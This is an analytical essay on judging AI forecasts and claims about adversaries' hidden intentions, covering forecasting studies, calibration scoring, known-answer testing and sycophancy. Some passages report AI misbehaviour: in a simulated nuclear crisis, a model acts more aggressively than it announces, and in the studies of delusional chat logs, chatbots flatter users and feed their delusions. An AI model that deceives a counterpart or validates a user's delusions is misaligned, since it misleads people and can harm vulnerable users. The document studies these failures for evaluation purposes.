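| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Average score |
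|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and other countries joining | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models were more reliable at tracing the economic and logistical effects of events than at interpreting ambiguous strategic intent. This is plausible, because a halt in gas production pushes up prices whatever anyone intends. But the comparison between economics and political signals depends on 16 questions, and some of the economic ones were easy. One asked whether attacks on tankers and refineries could lead to significant volatility in oil prices. The measure also rewards exaggeration, since a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by answering 70% and 0.70 by answering 100%.

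The results for the day before the war are more informative about intention. The United States had sent a huge force to the region while its negotiators were still talking to Iran in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the deployment would make it hard for President Trump to back down. When asked about strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also recognized that they looked close. But when asked next whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, they gave this a higher probability than Claude did and interpreted the same deployment mainly as leverage. The strikes began the next day. On the questions for the day before the war, Claude scored 0.81, Gemini 0.65 and GPT-5.4 0.63.

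The results are not enough to conclude that Claude is better at reading intentions. On 3 March, with nine countries involved and Israeli troops in Lebanon, the researchers asked the models whether more countries would join, whether several would start ground operations, and whether Iran would increase its support for Hezbollah. Claude scored 0.35, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The average for all five models was 0.55.

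Some of those low scores may change. The researchers waited at least a week for each event before marking it as not having happened, but they point out that it could still happen later. A model that correctly recognized an intention to escalate could lose points because the adversary needed ten days to act.

### AI against professional forecasters

Human accuracy is the natural comparison. In the best-known study of working analysts, published in 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they often gave probabilities closer to 50% than their accuracy justified. The analysts had classified information, so the study doesn't show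 how well anyone could have done from the news alone.

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. In the spring of 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of AI bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots trailed by an average of 1.25 points, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had trailed by 20. Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot in 2026. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence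 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections matter here. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Few of the benchmark's questions resemble the new geopolitical situations that governments ask about; one was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company also suspects that AI systems rely on prediction markets, where people bet on events. An earlier test found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it had seen.

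The newer Metaculus results are strong evidence that AI has caught up on general forecasting, but they don't show how well it can infer an intention that someone is hiding. For a question about how many cars Tesla will deliver, forecasters have good public data, and nobody at Tesla is trying to deceive them. If an AI bases a well-judged 15% chance of an attack on how often such crises end in war, its forecast may reflect nothing about what this particular leader has decided. The forecast can still be useful to a commander, as long as nobody presents it as knowledge of what the leader intends.

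Predicting what an adversary would do if something else happened is harder still. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

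A commander who asks "will they attack if we send ships?" wants to know what effect sending the ships would have. Governments tend to send ships when an attack already looks likely, so attacks may often follow deployments in the historical record even if deployments prevent some of them. An AI that merely reports this pattern could advise the commander to keep the ships at home when sending them would have prevented a war. Researchers are trying to measure how well an AI can predict the effects of an action with a strategy game, because they can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

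### Predicting a rival in a simulated crisis

Payne put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers and had them play 21 games. Before each move, a model had to predict its rival's next step on a scale from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options. Both sides then moved at the same time, and each announced an intended move that could differ from its real one.

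Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts fell within 50 points of the rival's move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini 3 Flash's 51%. These figures make the models look more accurate than they were, because the conventional options are close together on the scale. A full-scale assault is at 80 and large military exercises are at 40, so a forecast of the assault counted as accurate even if the rival only held exercises. Options at the nuclear end are at least 50 points apart, and usually more than 75, so a forecast there had to be almost exactly right.

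The worst errors came in games with a deadline. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had mostly been restrained and had lost every game against the other two models. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated suddenly. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out and predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the game's random accident rule then raised to full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's record came from situations in which it could still wait, so it was a poor guide to what the model would do on a last turn.

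A record of honesty could mislead in a similar way. At low levels of escalation, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range, they matched only 27% of the time and were more aggressive than announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to Claude's poor self-control, an error similar to mirror-imaging in human analysts. Payne calls it projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not consider that the mismatch might be deliberate.

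The rivals in these games were other AI models, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to human leaders. The game offered eight ways to make concessions, and no model ever chose one. That is a reason to be wary of using such models to play a real adversary, because an analyst who relied on them would probably miss a concession like Nikita Khrushchev's decision to take the Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

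Simpler games help show which part of the task is difficult. In a repeated game of hide-and-seek, *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found clearer evidence that models could use information they were given about an opponent than that they could infer it from the opponent's moves. So when an AI analyzes a briefing about an enemy commander well, that is weak evidence that it could have worked out the commander's character from his actions.

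Detecting lies also seems difficult. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which models judged whether other players were being deceptive with about 52% accuracy. The figure is rough because the test relied on the speaking models' own reports of whether they were honest. In most games of this type, the secret is fixed from the start, like the opponent's hidden card in one of the poker tests in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026). The game in *Confident at the moment of action* is closer to real intentions because a player can secretly choose a new royal piece during play.

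A model can also lose track of the situation before it tries to infer an adversary's intentions. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a war game in which each side saw only part of the map. About 58% of the illegal moves came from mistakes about what was hidden or had changed, such as giving orders to a unit that no longer existed.

### Turning "it plans to attack" into a forecast

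The claim that an adversary "plans to attack" can't be proved wrong, because the plan may still exist after a month without an attack. To make the claim testable, the listener has to ask for a particular act, a place, a deadline, a probability and a way to decide whether the act happened.

| What the AI says | A forecast that the listener can score |
|---|---|
| "It plans to attack us." | The chance that its forces fire into or enter our territory by midnight UTC on 31 January, according to our border command |
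| "It is preparing for war." | The chance that its government orders a general call-up of reservists by 15 January |
| "It wants a deal." | The chance that its foreign minister attends the talks in Geneva by 20 January |
| "It will attack if we reinforce." | The chance of an attack by 31 January if we send the brigade, and the chance if we don't |

The wording of a question matters. One question about the Iran war was whether Iran "could" begin pursuing ceasefire negotiations, and a strict reader could answer yes even if Iran never pursued them. "Will Iran's government publicly agree to talks by 31 March?" avoids this problem.

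The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots is a useful template. It includes today's date and the exact criteria for a yes. The bot must then write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This helps when forecasting attacks, because a vivid account of enemy plans makes it easy to forget that most weeks pass without an attack.

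A listener can use a claim about an adversary's intention to forecast an act, though the two are different. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy leader has decided to attack. Leaders can postpone an attack after deciding on it, as Hitler did more than twenty times before he attacked in the west in May 1940. So suppose a leader who has decided attacks within the month 60% of the time, and one who hasn't does so 2% of the time. The chance of an attack this month is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 31%. If the month passes without an attack, the chance that the leader had decided falls from 50% to about 29%. The quiet month is evidence against a decision to attack but does not rule it out.

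It also helps to ask for the probability of an attack by several deadlines, because the answers can be checked for consistency. If an AI gives a 30% chance of an attack within a week and 20% within a month, it has contradicted itself, since any attack within the week is also an attack within the month.

A private person can use the same method. If a chatbot says that a former partner "is planning something", its only evidence is probably what the user has typed, which is one side of the story. The user can ask what the person is likely to do, by what date, and what someone else could see. If the chatbot can't name any observable act, the user can't check the claim. If there has been a real threat, nobody should wait for the date to pass before getting help.

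Conditional forecasts take longer to check because each one can be scored only if its condition is met. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of an attack if the defender does nothing and 15% if it sends a brigade. The defender sends the brigade, and no attack comes. Its staff can score the 15% forecast but never the 60% one. If the staff records both forecasts every time, it can still learn something over many crises, because the defender will sometimes send a brigade and sometimes not, and the staff can score whichever forecast applied.

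## What do the AI's stated confidence and its track record show?

When an AI gives a 90% chance that a launcher is in a particular valley, the commander needs to know how often its 90% claims are right. One claim can't show this, because a system that is right nine times in ten is still sometimes wrong. The commander can start to measure it with a few dozen claims and their outcomes.

### Scoring ten claims

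Written as a formula, calibration means that for every probability p that a system states:

Pr(the claim is true | the system states p) = p

Suppose an AI system has made ten claims about launchers, and patrols have since checked them all.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Number of claims | Squared error of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | True | 4 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 90% | False | 1 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
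| 60% | True | 2 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 60% | False | 3 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that proved true. To compute it, the staff sort claims with similar probabilities into groups and weight each group's gap by the number of claims in the group. Four of the five claims at 90% were true (80%), a gap of 10 percentage points. Two of the five at 60% were true (40%), a gap of 20 points. Each group holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 15 points.

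The Brier score is the average squared error, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − outcome)²

The ten squared errors add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Unlike the measure in the Iran war study, the Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks a claim is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by answering 70% and 0.30 by answering 100%.

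A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help. Suppose a second system had given 60% for each of the same ten claims. Six were true, so its ECE is zero, but it gives the commander no reason to search one valley before another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about a model that always gives 70% confidence. The second system's Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first system's 0.225, so the Brier score, unlike the ECE, ranks the more useful system higher.

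This is because the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate true claims from false ones. Always stating the overall share of true claims, 60%, would score 0.24. The first system's calibration gaps add 0.025 (the average of 0.1² and 0.2²). Its ability to separate true claims from false ones subtracts 0.04 (0.2²), because the share of true claims in each group is 20 points away from the overall share. The result is 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04 = 0.225.

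Another measure, AUROC, measures only how well a system ranks its claims. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The first system scores 0.71 and the second 0.5, which is no better than chance. A commander with one patrol to search ten valleys mostly needs a good ranking, but one deciding whether to fire needs the probability itself to be right.

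Ten claims are far too few for a firm conclusion, since one different outcome would move a group's share by 20 points.

### Words, percentages and repeated answers

An AI can express its confidence in words, as in "the launcher is probably in the third valley". US intelligence agencies have a fixed scale for such words in *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by ODNI, the office that oversees them.

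| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The same directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence, because a confidence level describes the basis for the judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% estimate that depends on one informant. When a chatbot writes that it is "highly confident" of an attack, the reader can't tell whether the phrase describes the likelihood of the attack or the basis for the judgment.

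Readers often don't interpret probability words as the official scale defines them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public and asked what range of probabilities the writer meant. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was only 32% when participants saw the words alone. It rose to 66% when the range was printed in brackets after the word, but only to 39% when participants were given a link to the official table, partly because fewer than half of them opened it.

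A larger quiz, with more than 5,000 participants, found the widest disagreement over "realistic possibility". Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British official documents use the phrase for a 40–50% chance. Studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that readers take the same word to mean a higher probability when the consequences are worse. "A possible attack" may therefore sound more probable than "a possible delay", even if the writer meant the same probability by both.

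An AI may also mean something different from people when it uses a word like "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on eleven expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. The study did not test how often claims that models call "possible" come true.

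The listener can measure what a system's "very likely" means by counting how often those claims turn out to be true. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first gave each word the value that people assign to it. This usually helped to predict which of a model's answers were right, but for GPT-4o on one set of school mathematics problems the predictions were worse than chance. They then calculated new values for each model from its record of right and wrong answers, and the predictions improved. If 30 of a system's last 50 "very likely" claims were true, its "very likely" means about 60%, even if the official scale gives a different figure.

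Asking for a percentage removes the ambiguity of the words, and intelligence agencies have tried it. According to an article published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages in two of its main report series in 1976. Wintle and colleagues recount that a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside the words from 2004 to 2011, and that staff who had resisted the idea got used to it.

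In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence followed accuracy much more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than in chat models without extended reasoning. The average correlation was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models also gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% less often, in 61% of answers compared with 91%. So when a reasoning model's stated confidence goes from 70% to 90%, it is probably more likely to be right, even if neither number is correct.

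The listener can also ask the same question many times in new conversations and ignore the AI's stated confidence. If ten answers name six different valleys, the system is guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) applies this to longer answers by splitting them into separate assertions and comparing each with a set of repeated answers. This could show, for example, that a chatbot names the same ship every time but a different cargo.

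Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a system can repeat the same mistake. Staff could have asked about the site in Minab a hundred times and got "military facility" every time, because the database listed it as one. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. Sánchez (2026) gave six companies' models the same questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, and the models tended to fail on the same ones.

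I would ask the AI for a percentage and also ask the same question more than once, because an invented answer may change between attempts even when the AI gives it a high percentage. Somebody still has to compare the AI's answers with the facts to find out how often it is right.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

Developers rarely publish data on how well their models' stated confidence matches how often the models are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such calibration results. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, and their findings vary a great deal with the model and the task.

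ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about as well as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was among the newest Google models in the test, so a listener can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

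Fifty of the questions resemble claims about a hidden adversary, because the models had no access to the answers. One asked for the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models mostly stated about 25% confidence, which suggests they can tell when they are guessing. But the instructions seem to have given 25% as the value for a random guess, and the four answer options made that value obvious, whereas a commander who asks where a launcher is would give the model no such hints.

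Sánchez's test is closer to an analyst's work. The models had to answer 41 questions by combining facts from a collection of financial documents. In one version they received only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find them among many irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 4 to 18 points lower when the models searched for the documents themselves.

| Model and documents | Average confidence of answers at 90% or above | Share of those answers that were right |
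|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, all documents | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all documents | 98.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was nearly useless for telling its good answers from its bad ones. When it had only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Fable 5 was well calibrated except when it had to search, where it was somewhat overconfident. The table probably overstates the overconfidence of both models, because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong for their wording. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

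The largest failure came on questions that nobody had yet answered. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed those that were badly posed or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated chance of solving these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time, and its expected calibration error was 51 percentage points.

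Solving nine open problems is impressive, and the model's probabilities were useful for ranking the problems, though not as estimates of its chance of solving them. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.71, the same as for the first system in the worked example.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. Selecting only problems with high estimates picks up many whose estimates are too high. The same thing happens when an AI scans 10,000 sites and reports the twenty it is surest about. Even if it overestimates some sites and underestimates others, those twenty will include unusually many overestimates.

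### Checkable stand-ins: "Scalable Delphi"

Some estimates can never be checked against a known answer, such as the chance that a certain kind of attack on a hospital's computers succeeds. To test whether AI models can make such estimates, Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, first gave them similar questions with known answers. The title refers to the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's reasoning and then revise their estimates.

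The checkable questions were about how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For one of the three benchmarks, the researchers showed a model the success rates of 19 agents on 40 hacking challenges, with a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate a twentieth agent's rate. They averaged the estimates of five copies of the model, each playing a different security expert. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The estimates missed the true rate by about 5 points on average, while guessing the other agents' average rate missed by 12 to 20.

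These are good results, but finding a hidden enemy is much harder. The models could see almost the whole table of results, and the missing agent was usually a well-known product with a published description. A success rate over 40 or more tasks is also an average, which is easier to predict than a single fact such as which valley a launcher is in. Nobody was trying to hide the number or change it after the estimate.

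The result depended heavily on this information. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and true rates on the hacking challenges fell from 0.97 to −0.22. This is reassuring, because it suggests the models had been using the evidence and not just producing plausible numbers. But when an adversary hides well, the listener's AI lacks evidence too, like the models that weren't given the names.

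The models were also poor at estimating how far off they might be. Each gave a plausible range with its estimate, but the true value fell inside that range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, calibration was worst when the missing agent had done better than every agent in the table, and an enemy who does something new creates the same difficulty.

### Building a track record

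A listener can measure an AI's accuracy with known-answer questions, which are questions whose answers the listener already knows. To test how well a chatbot identifies cargo, for example, a naval staff can collect records of past voyages on which customs officers opened the containers. For each voyage, the staff can give the chatbot only the documents that existed before the inspection and ask what the ship was carrying.

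An AI's accuracy varies a lot with the kind of claim and the conditions, so the test questions should resemble those the staff ask in real cases, with the same data feeds and wording. The staff should leave out any voyage that made the news, because the chatbot's answer may draw on the coverage. To test claims about intentions, they can use crises that began after the model's training ended, as the Iran war study did.

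Some test questions should contain a false premise, such as "What weapons parts is this ship carrying?" about a ship full of furniture. A system that names a part has made up an answer to fit the question, which is the failure the test is meant to catch. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) cites a test in which doctors' case descriptions each contained one invented detail, and six models repeated or elaborated on that detail in 50% to 83% of their answers.

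Lavinda's own method compares a verified case with a copy in which one fact is wrong. For a small trial with the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, an instructor prepared cases in the style of chemistry lab results. The chatbot found three of the five planted errors when simply asked to evaluate the results, and the other two only after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct version. A trial with only faulty cases would have missed those concerns, and a system that doubts everything would have caught every error in it.

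Six conversations are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest why the AI shouldn't be able to recognize a test. If it gets a hint that something is wrong, it may check more carefully than it does in daily use, and its record will then look too good. The staff can mix the known-answer questions into ordinary work, with the usual wording and in new conversations. They should keep the questions and answers off any system the AI can search.

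Before they see the answers, the staff also need to decide how to score them, including whether a position 800 meters from the launcher counts as correct. An officer who decides this afterwards is likely to be more lenient with a confident, well-written answer. Scoring can also be too strict, as Sánchez found. The grading program could mark "$8.4M" wrong because the answer key had "$8.4 million", and accepting a few such equivalents changed 46 answers from wrong to right.

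Nobody should act on the system's claims until its test scores are available. Each new version of the model needs a new test, because a product that passed in March may run on a different model by June under the same name.

A private person can use the same idea. Adam Hourican could have told Ani about a second drone that didn't exist. If Ani had given it a call sign and an altitude, he would have learned that Ani produced such details whether or not there was a drone.

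### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the AI correctly answers 60 out of 60 questions whose answers are already known. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

The chance of no errors in n independent questions is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate. This chance is 5% when e is about 3/n. So after n answers with no errors, the listener can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

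| Correct answers in a row | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 25 | about 12% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

In Sánchez's review of the grading program, a person checked 25 answers that the program had passed and found no mistakes, yet the mistake rate could still have been as high as roughly 13%. (This is slightly above 3/25 because Sánchez used a slightly different method.) A single mistake also makes a noticeable difference. After one mistake in 60, the rate could be as high as about 8%.

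The rule assumes that the questions are independent and come from the same population as the real cases. Sixty questions about one harbor on one sunny day are closer to one test than to sixty, because whatever makes the system right about one ship probably makes it right about the others.

In the earlier example, the false alarm rate was only 5%, yet just 15% of the alarms were right. A staff that tested its system on 60 harmless ships and saw no false alarms could still have a system with that false alarm rate.

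### From claims that can be checked to claims that can't

An AI's track record helps staff judge its claims about an adversary's secrets only if its accuracy on claims they can check carries over to those they can't. Suppose staff can check 80% of the AI's claims, and 95% of those prove right. Its overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 76%, if every unchecked claim is wrong, to 96%, if every one is right. The track record alone doesn't narrow that range.

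The inference is strongest when the staff choose claims to check at random, before knowing how easy each will be to check, and then check all of them. A record of only the claims that happened to become checkable is much weaker evidence. The staff count a success if a patrol finds a launcher where the AI said it was, but if the patrol finds an empty field, they may decide that the launcher moved and leave the claim out.

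Sorting the known cases by how closely they resemble the hidden ones can help test whether accuracy carries over. Suppose the system correctly identifies 98% of ships in port, 90% of ships at sea with their transponders on, and 70% of those with their transponders off. The overall average, perhaps 92%, would be a bad guide to a ship that has its transponder off and whose crew is also using a false name. Even 70% is probably too high for that ship. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that real models became more overconfident as tasks got harder, so their stated confidence didn't fall enough to warn the user.

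The staff can also take evidence away from known cases, as Lorenz and Fritz did. If the system reports 90% confidence both with and without the satellite pictures, its confidence doesn't depend on having that evidence, and the listener should ignore it when the target is hidden. A drop to the base rate is a good sign, though the system could still fail when an adversary feeds it false pictures. Lorenz and Fritz regard such tests as necessary conditions, so failing one disqualifies an estimator, but passing gives it only partial support.

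Even if the system works as before, its track record can also fail to carry over to a setting where the share of armed ships is different. If half the ships in a test carried weapons, about 95% of the alarms from the system in the earlier example would be right, compared with 15% on the real route. The staff should therefore record how often the system catches real cases and how often it raises false alarms, and combine those rates with the share of ships on the route that carry weapons. The catch and false-alarm rates can themselves change once an adversary learns how the system works and adapts.

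For some claims there are hardly any similar cases with known answers. A staff testing whether a chatbot can spot shipments of nuclear components would struggle to find enough real ones to measure how many the chatbot catches. The staff could measure false alarms, because ordinary cargoes are plentiful, but the test would need a lot of them. If one ship in 10,000 carried such parts and the chatbot caught 90% of them, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.009% for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take more than 33,000 ordinary cargoes without a single false alarm.

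## Might the claim be false on purpose, through the AI or through the adversary?

An AI's score on old cargoes shows how often it is wrong when nobody is trying to influence the answer. In real use, a frightened user can push a chatbot towards a claim without noticing, a company can tune a system in its own favor, and an adversary can supply false evidence. The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Newer satellite pictures, for example, won't help if the chatbot is just agreeing with its user.

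### Four causes of a false claim

The most common cause of a false claim is probably honest error, in which the AI or its data are wrong but nobody's wishes shaped the answer. Examples include the outdated database entry for the school in Minab and coordinates that a model makes up because its training rewarded guessing.

Another cause is sycophancy, or role play, in which the chatbot adds whatever suits the story. A false claim may also serve an aim of the AI or of the company or agency that runs it. Or the adversary may have deceived the AI, in which case the AI can interpret its evidence correctly and still be wrong.

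| Cause | Whom the errors tend to suit | What is most likely to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Nobody in particular | Better or newer data |
| Sycophancy or role play | The user's beliefs, or the story so far | A neutral question in a new conversation |
| An aim of the AI or its operator | The AI or its operator, whoever is asking | A system whose makers have no such interest |
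| Deception by the adversary | The adversary | Data that the adversary can't control |

An analyst can often recognize sycophancy by changing only the question. Suppose a chatbot reads the same shipping documents in 40 separate conversations. In 20 of them, the analyst opens with a neutral question, and the chatbot reports weapons twice. In the other 20, the analyst first claims to be sure that there are weapons on board, and the chatbot reports them 15 times. Since the documents were the same, the analyst's stated opinion made most of the difference. If the chatbot reports weapons 15 times out of 20 either way, sycophancy is an unlikely explanation, and the analyst should look at who wrote the documents and who built the system.

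Press accounts of the false report about the Chinese ship describe the analyst's question only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread the manifest on its own or was led by a suspicion in the question.

An error that helps somebody is weak evidence that they caused it, because an honest error also exaggerates or understates the threat and so can help somebody too. A long run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence. If errors were equally likely to exaggerate or understate a threat, ten exaggerations in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries. But such a run can also be innocent, since developers may set an alarm to go off easily because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. That isn't deception if they tell the people who rely on the alarm.

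The causes can also combine. An adversary might plant a vague document that a sycophantic chatbot then reads as evidence of the specific plot its user expected.

### Chatbots that go along with the user

Adam Hourican went into the street because of a warning from a character in an app, so role play is a likely explanation in his case. Researchers have since studied many similar conversations.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined chat logs containing 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the messages with a known model involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behavior and used a language model to label each message with the ones it showed. People checked 560 of these labeling decisions, and the labeling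 model matched their majority view 78% of the time.

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

Three of the 19 users felt somebody was watching them. Another user, discussing whether the AI was sentient, cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence that it wasn't. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress, which is a claim about an adversary's intent.

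These figures describe people whom chatbots had apparently already harmed, and the study had no comparison group, so they don't show how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. Of the 28 behaviors, a chatbot's claim to have access or abilities it can't have would be especially useful to measure, but the language model and the human checkers agreed on it barely more often than chance.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same logs to study how users and chatbots influenced each other. They marked each message that endorsed a delusion and estimated how much it raised the odds of further ones. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its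 later ones.

When a chatbot repeats a warning an hour later, it may be doing so only because it gave the warning before. The method can show only that some messages tend to follow others, not that one causes the other. A proper experiment would have to feed people delusions, which would be unethical.

Some chatbots resist this pull. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a conversation in which a researcher had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe over 116 turns that reality was a computer simulation. Each model answered a new message from Lee with none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on several behaviors. The risk score covers accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score covers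 challenging the delusion, showing concern, calming Lee down and directing him to other people for help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The conversation history had opposite effects on different models. Compared with no history, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 with 50 turns. The researchers used one invented conversation and mostly collected one reply per combination, but these limitations can't explain such a large gap between the two groups of models.

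Grok's replies suggest that cues in a user's message can start role play. When Lee told it he was in love with it, without other context, the model replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers tried a version that gave the chatbot a name and mentioned shared discoveries, it declared its love. Its reasoning sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never checked. A frightened person who describes an enemy vividly could give the same cues unintentionally.

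Nicholls and colleagues ended by revealing that the conversation was a test and asking each model to assess it. Gemini accurately described how the replies had fed the delusion, but GPT-4o defended them. A user who asks a chatbot to step outside the story may therefore learn something if it admits a problem, but not much if it denies one.

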